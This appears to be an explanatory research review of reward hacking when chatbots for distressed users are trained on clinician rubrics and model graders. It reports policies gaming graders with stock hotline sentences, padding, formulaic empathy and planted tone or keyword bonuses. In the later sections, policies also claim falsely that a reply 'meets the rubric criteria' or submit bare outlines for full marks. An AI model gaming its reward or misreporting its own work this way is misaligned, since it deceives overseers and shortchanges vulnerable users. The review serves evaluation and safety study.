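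The clinicians rewrote 88.5% of the drafted criteria and cut the weight of disclaimers to about 5% of the total. Even so, 669 of the 718 finished rubrics contain at least one. Rein and colleagues say openly that this reflects their drafting menu and is not a clinical finding. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 met only 5.4% to 10.9% of the disclaimer criteria, while the best met 84.6%. A policy that trained on such rubrics could collect most of those points with one sentence. (The researchers don't license DistressBench for training, partly because optimising against its rubrics would spoil it as a test.)

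DistressBench grades only the last reply of a conversation, on the grounds that criteria met in an earlier reply don't help someone reading the last one. In a sample of 120 longer conversations that had lost points on resources, there were 25 in which the chatbot had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of the final reply. The rule is defensible in a test, but if training used it and could end a conversation after any turn, the safest strategy for the policy would be to repeat the hotline in every reply.

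### A warning that passes for a question

A hotline sentence can earn points for more than the referral. The lenient grader from the layoff example gives "If you are thinking of suicide, call 988" 9 of the 20 points. It correctly awards 4 for naming a source of human help, but it also awards 5 for asking about self-harm, although the sentence contains no such question.

Asking "Have you had thoughts of killing yourself?" earns 5 points, while the lenient grader gives the warning all 9. A reply with the warning therefore scores 0.20 higher than an otherwise identical reply with the question, and GRPO trains the model to replace the question with the warning. A reply could contain both, but the question would add nothing to the score because the warning already earns full points.

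Graders in the medical and science runs often gave credit for claims that they inferred from context but that the reply never stated. These made up 17.9% of the 53,447 false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

Rubrics may leave unclear what counts as recognizing a risk. Rein and colleagues tested whether subtle signs of distress or vaguely worded criteria explained why clinicians disagreed so often about recognition, but neither explanation fit the data. The remaining explanation was that clinicians interpreted the same criterion differently. For example, one clinician reads "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt" as requiring an explicit statement, while another accepts a reply that simply acts on the danger. The guidelines did not specify which reading was correct. A training grader can therefore use the more generous reading, which a hotline sentence fits well, without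 making a clear mistake.

The difference matters because the man's answer should determine what comes next. FirstAidBench is another benchmark for mental health conversations. Its *Technical Report* points out that the manual for Mental Health First Aid, a training course for laypeople, emphasises assessing suicide risk directly and responding in proportion to it.

### When the referral is missing

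Chatbots also make the opposite mistake. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), written for TIME in October, summarised the DistressBench results as showing that chatbots spot distress well but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Voss (2026) went further in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, writing that in about 35% of conversations the models recognised that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline.

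The 35% figure measures something narrower. Across the 25 models, 36,337 replies met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of these cases, or 35.3%, the reply missed at least one resource criterion, such as a particular crisis service or safety step that the clinician had asked for. Rein and colleagues then examined 200 of the 12,824 cases at random:

| Among the 200 sampled cases | Share |
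|---|---|
| Offered some route to human help during the conversation | 94.5% |
| Offered one in the final reply | 82.0% |
| Named a crisis line or emergency service at some point | 77.0% |
| Offered no route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| Offered no route at all | 5.5% |

Only about one in fifty people whose crisis the model recognised would have received no route to human help (5.5% of 35.3% is 1.9%). The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.4%. Far more often, the help was incomplete or generic. Even among sampled conversations that met no resource criterion, 91% offered some route, typically a general one where the case called for a specific service.

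A generic hotline sentence would not meet most of the criteria the models missed, so rewarding any mention of a hotline would not correct most of these failures. That reward would be sensible if models usually said nothing about human help. The same sentence that is unnecessary for the nervous student is often inadequate for someone in danger, so a policy can make needless referrals to some users and inadequate ones to others.

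It is also uncertain how much a missed resource criterion harms a reply. Rein and colleagues had the models compare their own replies with the clinicians' reference replies, and 39.4% of the explanations concerning resources included an explicit argument that leaving the resource out was right. This could be a blind spot or a reasonable disagreement, and the researchers leave that question to clinicians. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for replies that the clinician would not send. But the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies to send, so their overall judgements don't settle the question.

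Newer models seem to be getting better at connecting people with help. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (Transluce, 2026) covers more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Transluce, a nonprofit, worked with over 30 clinical experts to define the behaviours its automated judges checked for. Recent models helped connect users to human support much more often than models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The evaluation doesn't show what caused the improvement, although OpenAI had listed guiding people "toward real-world support" among the aims of its October 2025 update to ChatGPT.

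Mpathic, a startup that tests models for AI companies, reported less favourable results. According to GeekWire, its clinician-led benchmark found that leading models generally avoided harm and often recognised distress, but consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a crisis. In both this benchmark and DistressBench, models were weaker at responding to distress than at recognising it. The Transluce result is compatible with both, since models can improve a great deal and still give incomplete help.

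None of these results shows how often chatbots refer people who don't need it. DistressBench contains only suicide and self-harm cases, and Transluce simulated people in crisis, so an extra hotline referral could rarely count as a mistake. A developer who monitored only such tests would not notice if a drop in under-referral came with a rise in over-referral.

### What makes a referral useful

A useful referral responds to signs of risk in the conversation, which can be as indirect as a request for help with a farewell letter. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests and help with the task anyway. A model that wrote the farewell letter and added a hotline at the bottom would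 still satisfy a referral criterion.

Urgency should also change the reply. In DistressBench, average scores hardly differed between people who were planning to harm themselves (0.700) and people who were already acting on such plans (0.719). One deployed model had a filter that responded to the wrong signs, returning an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations with escalating agitation but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A fixed safety sentence is less harmful than an empty reply, but it also fails to adapt to the person's situation.

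When to refer someone to help depends on what they have already said. If someone has taken an overdose, emergency help belongs in the first line. With the man who lost his job, it makes more sense to ask about suicidal thoughts before deciding whether he needs a crisis line tonight or a way to start talking to his wife. If he has just said that he called the hotline yesterday, repeating the number suggests that the reply ignored what he said. If the app already shows a banner with crisis resources, the number in the reply may add very little. Transluce found that, apart from these banners, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the interfaces developers use.

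The referral also has to suit the person. DistressBench's resource criteria are based on US services, but 988 can't help someone in Lagos. Even in the US, some people have reasons to avoid it. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024), which draws on people who had sought support from crisis hotlines, discusses police involvement, forced hospitalisation and the tracking of callers' locations. This is an advocacy organisation's argument and doesn't show how often these things happen, but it gives a reason to ask what kind of help someone would accept. A chatbot gets no credit for asking under a criterion like "provides 988".

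For some people, a friend or relative is a better first contact than a hotline. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature that lets users name a trusted person for the chatbot to contact if the user is in distress. But Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be difficult for someone already in crisis. The man in the example might not want his wife to be the contact, so even this option would need a conversation first.

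A referral shouldn't end the conversation when the person still wants to talk. Nick Jacobson, the lead developer of the therapy chatbot Therabot, told Hepburn, host of the podcast CrisisTalk, that some people in a crisis may refuse more intensive care. He would rather not withhold a resource they are willing to use, so his team trained Therabot to attempt crisis intervention itself. The FirstAidBench report is more cautious and treats a clear handoff to human support as the minimum when risk is high. A chatbot can do both by giving the handoff and staying in the conversation while the person decides whether to call. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* lists a lack of conversational continuity among the weaknesses of the models it examined, along with missing resources and a failure to acknowledge risk explicitly.

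There is little evidence on how distressed people react to automatic referrals. Rein and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help, but a refusal differs from a supportive reply that includes a stock phone number. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line has said it is unclear who follows through on a referral and whether the handoff works. A grader can't assess either from the transcript, which ends before anyone makes the call.

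## Longer replies and stock empathy

Adding a hotline number to earn a point lengthens a reply by one sentence, but a policy that also earns points for acknowledgements, explanations and advice can write several times as much as before. In emotional support, much of the added text is likely to be stock empathy, such as repeating what the person said or reassuring them in phrases that would fit anyone. The figures on length come from medical rubrics, and the closest evidence on stock empathy comes from a counselling experiment that used a preference reward model.

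### Why replies grow

In the layoff example, reply A scores 16 of 20 points because it doesn't suggest anyone the man could call. If the policy adds six tips, one of which is to talk to a counsellor, the score rises to 20, and the other five tips don't lower it. More generally, if an added sentence has probability $p$ of meeting a criterion that the reply doesn't yet meet, and that criterion carries $w$ of the rubric's $W$ points, the sentence raises the expected score by $pw/W$. The increase may be tiny, but an added sentence can lower the score only if it does something the rubric penalises.

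Few criteria penalise padding, and even those deduct points only once. If the clinician added "gives advice the man did not ask for (−3)", a reply with ten unwanted tips would lose the same 3 points as a reply with one.

In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters (very roughly 350 to 950 words). On HealthBench questions, the same policy's replies grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The researchers then compared replies to the same prompt at eight points in training. Length had a correlation of 0.525 with the share of presence criteria met and practically none (−0.005) with the share of absence criteria met. Among individual kinds of criteria, safety disclaimers correlated most strongly with length (0.421).

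These correlations don't prove that presence criteria caused the growth in length. Length and presence scores both rose during training, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Comparing each prompt only with itself controls for prompt difficulty but doesn't remove this shared trend.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came closer to a causal test by training the same 7B model on the same medical rubrics with two different rewards. The ordinary reward measured only recall, the weighted share of criteria that a reply met. The other combined recall with precision, the share of a reply's sentences that were both necessary and factually correct. With the ordinary reward, replies were 2.6 times as long but met a similar share of the criteria. The model could evidently have met about as many criteria with far less text, but the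 ordinary reward did not penalize the extra text.

### What the extra text costs the reader

Longer replies contain more mistakes. In the data from Mahmoud and colleagues, replies that met more presence criteria made more factual claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more false ones (0.204), but the share of claims that were false did not change (−0.008). Many claims in a supportive conversation are about the user, such as "you've been carrying this alone for months". A chatbot that makes more of these guesses will probably be wrong about the user more often, though nobody has measured this.

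Long replies can also hide the most important advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces one medical reply in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The evidence for limiting reply length is mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training made replies four times as long, but cutting them by 42% hardly changed their scores on the physicians' criteria. Ryu and colleagues, however, saw a large benefit from their shorter replies. Their trained policy beat the untrained model in 68.0% of rubric-free comparisons under the combined reward, up from 10.6% under the ordinary reward.

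Two differences may explain this. The combined reward discouraged unnecessary and false sentences in particular, whereas a general cut can leave the same poor decision in fewer words. Ryu and colleagues also gave their judge the instructions from the Mahmoud study, which explicitly value conciseness. (They report that their policy still beat the untrained model under other instructions.)

### MindEval and how far to trust it

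Length matters more when the user is in distress, because they have to read the reply and respond to it, whereas a long answer to a medical question may at least be useful as reference material. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical psychologists to design a benchmark that can capture this. The researchers are mainly at Sword Health, a company that develops its own mental health models. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model being tested plays the clinician, and a third model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes, which are averaged to give the MindEval score.

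None of the twelve models in the original test averaged more than 3.83. They did worst on the AI-specific communication quality axis, where scores ranged from 1.75 to 3.11. Pombal writes in *Inside MindEval* that this axis is meant to catch templated validation such as "Thanks for sharing", excessive apologies and hedging, over-explanation, and invented details.

The models averaged more than ten sentences per turn. One psychologist who read the transcripts reported "having to re-read it multiple times to piece it together". When the researchers told the models to write fewer than four sentences, the average score rose, but the best model's score fell. Brevity seems to help most models in this setting, though the best ones apparently benefited from writing more.

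Four psychologists rated 60 conversations to check the judge. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was only 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists. It was 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge and individual psychologists, and 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average. When two models had talked to the same patient, the judge agreed with the psychologists' average on which did better 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

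So the judge agrees with psychologists about as well as psychologists agree with each other, which isn't very well. Averaging MindEval scores over many conversations can probably detect a clear change in a policy, but a single conversation's score is weak evidence. The benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone gets better, and it leaves out imminent self-harm and other crises. Its simulated patients also share more openly and accept suggestions more readily than real people tend to.

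### Two hundred steps on psychologists' choices

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used MindEval to follow a counselling policy through training. Their reward model learned from preferences that the team derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. It gives a reply $y$ in conversation $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, such that the probability of a psychologist preferring reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$ is

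$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. On test data, the reward model scored the preferred reply higher 78% of the time.

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which the team had already fine-tuned for clinical appropriateness. At each of 200 steps, it generated sixteen possible next replies to each of 32 conversations from a private dataset. The reward model scored the replies, and the team updated the policy with a variant of GRPO.

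The reward kept rising throughout. The MindEval score rose to a peak of 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average over steps 150 to 200:

| MindEval axis | Peak | Late training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
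| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |
| **Overall** | **3.69** | **3.39** | **−0.30** |

AI-specific communication accounts for half of the overall decline. The policy's clinical knowledge held up fairly well, but its replies became much more formulaic.

The size of the decline is somewhat uncertain. The peak is the best of many checkpoints, so part of its lead may be luck. The MindEval judge also had instructions about length, and the policy's replies had become longer, so some of the fall may be a direct penalty for that. GLM 5.2 produced the scores above, but scores from Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the same conversations also fell from the peak to the last step, by 0.31 and 0.54 points respectively. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because Pombal reports that language-model judges agreed with each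 other more than with the psychologists.

### The patterns that spread

By the end of training, about 60% of the policy's replies to new conversations opened with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. To look for other habits, the researchers used a list of twenty patterns. A language model had compiled the list during a parallel run that penalised such patterns as they appeared. Over 90% of the reward-only policy's replies showed at least one of the patterns, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start.

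Most of the twenty fall into five groups. The last column gives invented examples of rubric criteria that each habit might satisfy:

| Group | What the reply does | A criterion it might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Repeats at length what the person just said before asking anything | "Acknowledges the person's situation" |
| Unearned insight | Tells the person what they have realised or achieved before they have said so | "Recognises the person's strengths" |
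| Reassurance | Promises, unasked, that an exercise will be no burden and needn't go perfectly | "Reduces pressure on the person" |
| Stacked questions | Asks several questions at once or offers a menu of answers | "Explores what lies behind the distress" |
| Mini-lectures | Explains why a technique works when nobody asked | "Provides psychoeducation" |

One pair of replies in the paper shows the difference. A person with an ill grandfather says praying is all they can do about the stress. The reward-only policy begins with "Okay", calls prayer a meaningful way to cope, lists the person's worries back to them and says prayer is their way of taking care of themselves. It then asks whether they want to talk about something else or keep going, and ends by saying it is there for them. The policy from the run with penalties says it is glad they have prayer to turn to and asks what they pray for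 when they think of their grandfather. This second reply is shorter, and its question is easier and more interesting to answer.

These habits become a problem when a policy repeats them in most conversations, whatever the person has said. None of them is bad in itself. Counsellors deliberately restate what people say, and Baldo and colleagues note that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless.

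The 90% figure also needs some caution. Several entries in the catalogue describe unrequested explanations, so one mini-lecture can count more than once. The instructions for compiling the catalogue also listed stacked questions, formulaic openers and excessive length as typical faults, so it is less surprising that the model found them. The near-tripling during training is stronger evidence, because overlapping entries would have inflated the count at the start as well.

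### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

One possible explanation is that the reward model was given only one new reply at a time. If it were given a conversation in which the policy had already replied "Okay" three times, it might score the fourth lower. Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy write up to four replies to a simulated user. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward for the whole exchange.

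This did not prevent the drift. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The chatbot went back to stacking questions and offering menus of options, and it also inflated its praise and closed with ritual questions such as whether there was "anything else" to discuss. Showing the reward model the repetition helps only if it has learned to penalize repetition.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of the catalogued patterns and the other showed at least one. They then trained a new policy. The reward and the MindEval score diverged again, mostly because of different patterns. One was very short replies, such as "Night." or "Talk soon.", that closed a conversation without warmth. The original and retrained reward models had almost identical accuracy on the test set (78.5% and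 78.6%), so test accuracy did not predict which faults a policy would exploit.

Rewarding variety directly may work better. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) notes that language models get high empathy ratings for single replies but reuse the same sequences of supportive moves more than people do. It combines a reward for empathy with a reward for moves not used in earlier turns. On a 4B model, this combination reduced repeated moves by 26.3% and scored higher on both empathy and variety than training on empathy quality alone.

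### What would happen with a rubric grader?

The failure to detect repetition is the part of the counselling result most likely to apply to rubric graders. A grader that scores one reply at a time can correctly mark "acknowledges the person's feelings" as met in a thousand conversations, even if the policy has learned a formula and used the same sentence in all of them.

The specific habits are less likely to carry over to rubric-based training. A preference reward model learns preferences that nobody wrote down, and this one apparently gave higher scores to replies that open with "Okay", which a rubric doesn't reward. A policy trained on a rubric would more likely learn whatever the criteria reward, which could still include long acknowledgements and unrequested explanations.

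A rubric score cannot exceed 1.00, and once every reply in a group reaches it, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. A preference reward model's score has no ceiling, so a slightly more exaggerated reply may always score higher. However, a preference reward model can give a rambling reply a lower score even if nobody wrote a criterion against rambling. In the transcript TherapyGym shows, a policy trained on a clinical rating scale appears to become less formulaic. Drift towards stock empathy is therefore a plausible but undemonstrated risk of rubric training.

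Outsiders can't repeat the counselling run, because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary. Sword Health also developed the benchmark, and three of the study's five authors helped create it. The paper proposes a remedy, which looks better the worse the reward-only run performs. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a policy to write stories using public prompts and a public reward model. The policy's score on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". This result makes it less likely that the overall pattern is an artefact of the company's data.

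### Weighting empathy by what the person needs

A fixed rubric that always rewards validation encourages the policy to validate everyone. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, tried changing the rubric at every turn. (This is a different team from the one behind TherapyGym.) Their method, CARE, uses a language model to read the conversation and write criteria for the next reply under three headings: cognitive empathy (understanding the person's situation), affective empathy (recognising and accepting their feelings) and proactive empathy (helping them move forward). It also sets the weights, and the reward is

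$$r = \sum_{d} w_d \, \bar{s}_d$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of heading $d$, the three weights add up to 1, and $\bar{s}_d$ is the reply's average score on the criteria under that heading.

Affective empathy received a weight of 0.45 for a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal. For someone with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, it received 0.25, and proactive empathy received 0.45. If an extra sympathetic sentence raised the affective score from 0.4 to 0.8, it would add 0.18 to the reward in the parent's case and 0.10 in the case of the pipe, compared with 0.13 in both under equal weights. The weights reduce the reward for extra sympathy when the person needs something else, but they still reward it. Only the criteria can discourage it, and CARE's definition of affective empathy includes a warning against exaggerated or formulaic displays.

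The researchers tested both parts on SentientBench, which simulates users whose emotions change during the conversation. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the policy trained with the full method scored 91.4. The score fell to 64.2 when the three weights were kept equal, and to 41.6 when six fixed criteria replaced the ones written for each turn. Adapting the criteria therefore seems to matter more than adapting the weights. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the training grader and the judge were both DeepSeek models.

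CARE may also reduce uniform warmth. The researchers compared MICA, an earlier method for training emotional support models, with a version of CARE built on it. The MICA model mostly paraphrased what users said, whatever their emotion, while the CARE model asked more questions, offered more new perspectives and varied its approach more with the user's emotion. On another benchmark, EQBench3, the CARE model scored lower than the MICA model for warmth under all three judges but higher for human-like interaction. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, warmth fell from 10.56 to 8.20 and human-likeness rose from 6.10 to 6.92.

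However, a policy could lower its average warmth by being cooler with everyone, so a lower average doesn't show that the warmth fits the person. The analysis of supportive moves compared whole training methods and left out the version with equal weights, so it can't show how much of the added variety comes from the weighting.

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology chose between anonymous replies from CARE and two earlier methods. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, about twice as often as either alternative. But they judged single replies, so they too could have missed a phrase that CARE's policy repeated in every conversation. CARE's policies also trained for only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether a policy trained for longer could learn a formula that satisfies even a changing rubric.

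## Graders swayed by tone, agreement and self-praise

Stock empathy can earn points because it looks like the acknowledgement that a criterion requires. A reply can also gain points from wording that no criterion requires, if that wording makes the grader more generous about the rest. Researchers often call this weakness sycophancy, but the word covers three different problems in a grader, and fixing one may not help with the others.

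### Three problems under one name

A grader may credit a reply for praising itself. Reply B in the layoff example could end with "This response is safe, compassionate and complete", and a careless grader might take that as evidence that the reply meets the criteria. The sentence doesn't help the man, so a developer can make the grader ignore it without losing anything useful.

A grader may also give credit for a warm or flattering tone. "You're showing incredible strength just by reaching out" doesn't acknowledge the secret the man is keeping from his wife, but it could lead the grader to pass a borderline reply. This is harder to correct because warmth is part of what a person in distress needs, so the grader can't simply ignore it.

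Finally, a grader may reward agreement with the user even when agreeing does harm. Suppose the man adds that his wife would only panic if he told her. A reply could say, "You know her best, and protecting her from this shows how much you care." That is kind, specific to him, and arguably meets the criterion about acknowledging the concealment, but it also encourages him to keep hiding the layoff. The clinician's five criteria don't penalise this, so even the strict grader would deduct nothing. Harmful agreement is therefore often a problem with the rubric as well as the grader.

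### Planting a bias in a clean grader

A real grader may have many biases at once, and nobody knows their size, so it is hard to say which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader applies the rubric and a second looks only for a chosen feature. The training reward is

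$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if not. The researchers can follow the two parts separately and see whether a rising reward comes from better replies or from the bonus.

In the layoff example, a bonus of 0.5 equals 10 of the 20 points, as much as acknowledging the man's situation and asking about self-harm combined. If self-praise earned that bonus, one sentence of self-praise would raise reply B from the strict grader's 0.50 to 1.00, above reply A's 0.80, and GRPO would reinforce the template.

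The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with Qwen3.5-27B as both graders. They tested bonuses for four features on each: particular words, a well-wishing tone, explicit self-praise, and a fixed format. On HealthBench, the keyword bonus rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free to ask", and the tone bonus rewarded polite or reassuring closings. The policy learned to exploit every HealthBench bonus except the one for format. On the instruction-following tasks, it never learned to exploit the tone bonus.

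The table shows how the HealthBench policies scored after training:

| Training reward | HealthBench score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.8 | – |
| Clean rubric score | 47.4 | +4.6 |
| With bonus for keywords | 44.4 | +1.6 |
| With bonus for tone | 43.2 | +0.4 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | −6.7 |

The bonus for a reassuring closing eliminated nearly all the improvement the policy would have gained from training. A friendly last line is harmless in itself, so the damage presumably occurs because a mediocre reply with the right closing scores higher than a better reply without it, and training stops selecting for better medical content.

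The damage should be partly temporary, because once every reply in a group has the closing, the bonus cancels out and the replies again differ only in their clean scores. But the policies didn't fully recover before their runs ended, and the one trained with the self-praise bonus finished below its starting point. The paper doesn't explain why self-praise did so much more damage. Each setting had only one main run, so the exact differences between the biases deserve little weight.

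A general-purpose benchmark might not have revealed any of this. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of replies, the HealthBench policy trained with the tone bonus scored 10.7 and the cleanly trained one 10.6. In the instruction-following runs, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored lower than the cleanly trained one on a test of following instructions (23.7 versus 33.3) but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features that the policies had learned to produce.

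CHERRL shows how a policy responds to a biased grader. It can't show how biased real graders are, because the researchers chose which features earned a bonus and how large the bonus was. The clean grader is also an imperfect reference. Two of the researchers scored a sample from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Which biases a policy finds first

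The policies took very different amounts of time to find the bonuses. On HealthBench, the friendly closings took hold after 68 steps in the tone run and 91 in the keyword run, while self-praise took 460. (The researchers date this from the step at which the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature have both passed a threshold.)

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how often the feature already accompanies good answers. They measured this over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, with an odds ratio:

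$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Good answers are those with a clean score above 0.5. Of these, $a$ have the feature and $b$ don't. Of the poor answers, $c$ have it and $d$ don't. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor ones.

| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
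| HealthBench, keywords | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, keywords | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Under the proposed mechanism, if a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, even before the bonus has much effect. The policy then produces the feature more often and so receives the bonus more often. If the feature mostly appears in poor answers, training on the clean score discourages it, and the bonus must outweigh that effect before the feature becomes more common.

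The data fit this reasonably well, but there are only six runs, and the highest odds ratio belongs to the feature whose bias was found third. No odds ratio exceeds 1.09, so even the biases that the policies found soonest had features only weakly associated with good answers. The experiment is mainly evidence that a bias takes longer to find when its feature tends to come with bad answers. It did not test how much sooner a policy would find a feature that is strongly associated with good ones.

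How often a feature appears may also matter, because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes. The researchers attribute the two failed runs to the rarity of the feature. Self-praise is presumably also rare in an untrained model's medical answers, which could partly explain its late start. The size of the bonus also plays a role. Raising the bonus for "feel free" closings from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70.

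Warmth is probably a much better sign of quality in emotional support than a polite closing is in a medical answer, because it is part of what makes a supportive reply good. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of written answers to mental health questions, hints at this. Mental health professionals rated answers from three language models and from therapists on a public forum. The four sources ranked in the same order for empathy and overall quality. Llama 3.3 scored highest (4.22 out of 5 for empathy and 4.29 for overall quality) and the forum therapists lowest (2.72 and 2.60). Four sources are too few to establish a correlation, but it would be surprising if there were none.

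Suppose 60% of a policy's good replies to distressed users contain a clearly warm sentence, compared with 30% of its poor ones. The odds ratio is then (0.6/0.4)/(0.3/0.7) = 3.5. By the CHERRL explanation, a policy would find a grader's excessive reward for warmth almost at once. Developers would also have trouble noticing the problem, since they would expect replies to get warmer if training were going well.

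A bias of this kind would also be easy to exploit. In the CHERRL study, the untrained Qwen3-4B produced the tone feature in 98.7% of attempts when asked to, and the format feature in 66%. Features that the model could easily produce spread quickly once they emerged in training. The "feel free" closings went from 20% to 60% of the high-scoring replies in 18 steps.

CHERRL's bonus is all or nothing, so a policy that always adds the closing gains nothing by adding a second one. With a real grader, the problem could be smaller or larger than CHERRL suggests, depending on how the grader scores warmth. If it responds only to whether a reply is warm at all, its bias will stop mattering once every reply is warm. But if it gives more credit for more warmth, the policy can keep raising its score by becoming more effusive.

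### Self-praise that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues cite several earlier rubric-training projects that ran into self-praise or a flattering tone even though no one had added a bias. A separate team (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since measured self-praise in detail in *OPD Before RL*, training small models on the science questions in RubricHub with Qwen3-32B as the grader. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of one policy's replies for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, structure or length.

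One task was to write a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's reply included claims that it had presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it 1.000. Another policy's reply, which contained formulas for the required quantities, received 0.648.

The researchers then had the same grader rescore the flagged replies, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. The policy's average score over all replies fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A script that checked the quotations accounted for only 0.018 of the drop, so most of it came from the grader's rescoring. Qwen3-32B was evidently able to discount much of the self-praise, but its original instructions didn't require this.

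Some of the drop may reflect stricter grading. The researchers compared the policy with a second one whose average hardly changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but they had flagged and regraded only 1.7% of the second policy's replies. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the new instructions would lower the scores of ordinary, honest replies.

The self-praise probably started before reinforcement learning, when the policy learned to imitate answers by a larger model that had the rubric and instructions to maximise its score. The instructions also said not to mention the rubric, but Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the larger model's answers included self-praise anyway. The second policy had instead learned from the larger model by writing its own replies, while training moved its probabilities for each next word towards the larger model's, so it never copied a complete answer.

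In a further run without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy still learned to exploit the grader, this time by writing outlines. One reply about computer storage received 30 out of 30 points even though it included directions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and "Discuss the performance implications" and no proper explanation. By step 896, a rule that looked for such outlines flagged 42.6% of replies, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

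These results come from science questions, and the study doesn't report a similar analysis for its health questions. The grader also judged all of a reply's criteria in a single call without explaining its verdicts, which may have made it easier to fool than a grader that judges them one at a time. Still, both tricks have obvious equivalents in a supportive conversation. A chatbot could tell the man, "I've acknowledged how hard this is and checked that you're safe", when it has done neither. It could also write "It would be important to explore any thoughts of self-harm" without asking him about them.

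Users would find it odd for a chatbot to praise its own replies, and a developer who read a few dozen transcripts would probably notice. Self-praise is therefore less worrying in a wellbeing chatbot than excess warmth or agreement, which users may welcome. Developers have the most reason to look for self-praise if they begin by fine-tuning on replies that a model wrote to fit a clinician's rubric.

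### How well models judge counselling

Most evidence on how real graders treat emotional support comes from comparing them with human experts. For *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues recruited 100 professionals to judge answers to 100 questions. Five of them rated each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Nine language models then rated the same answers by the same criteria.

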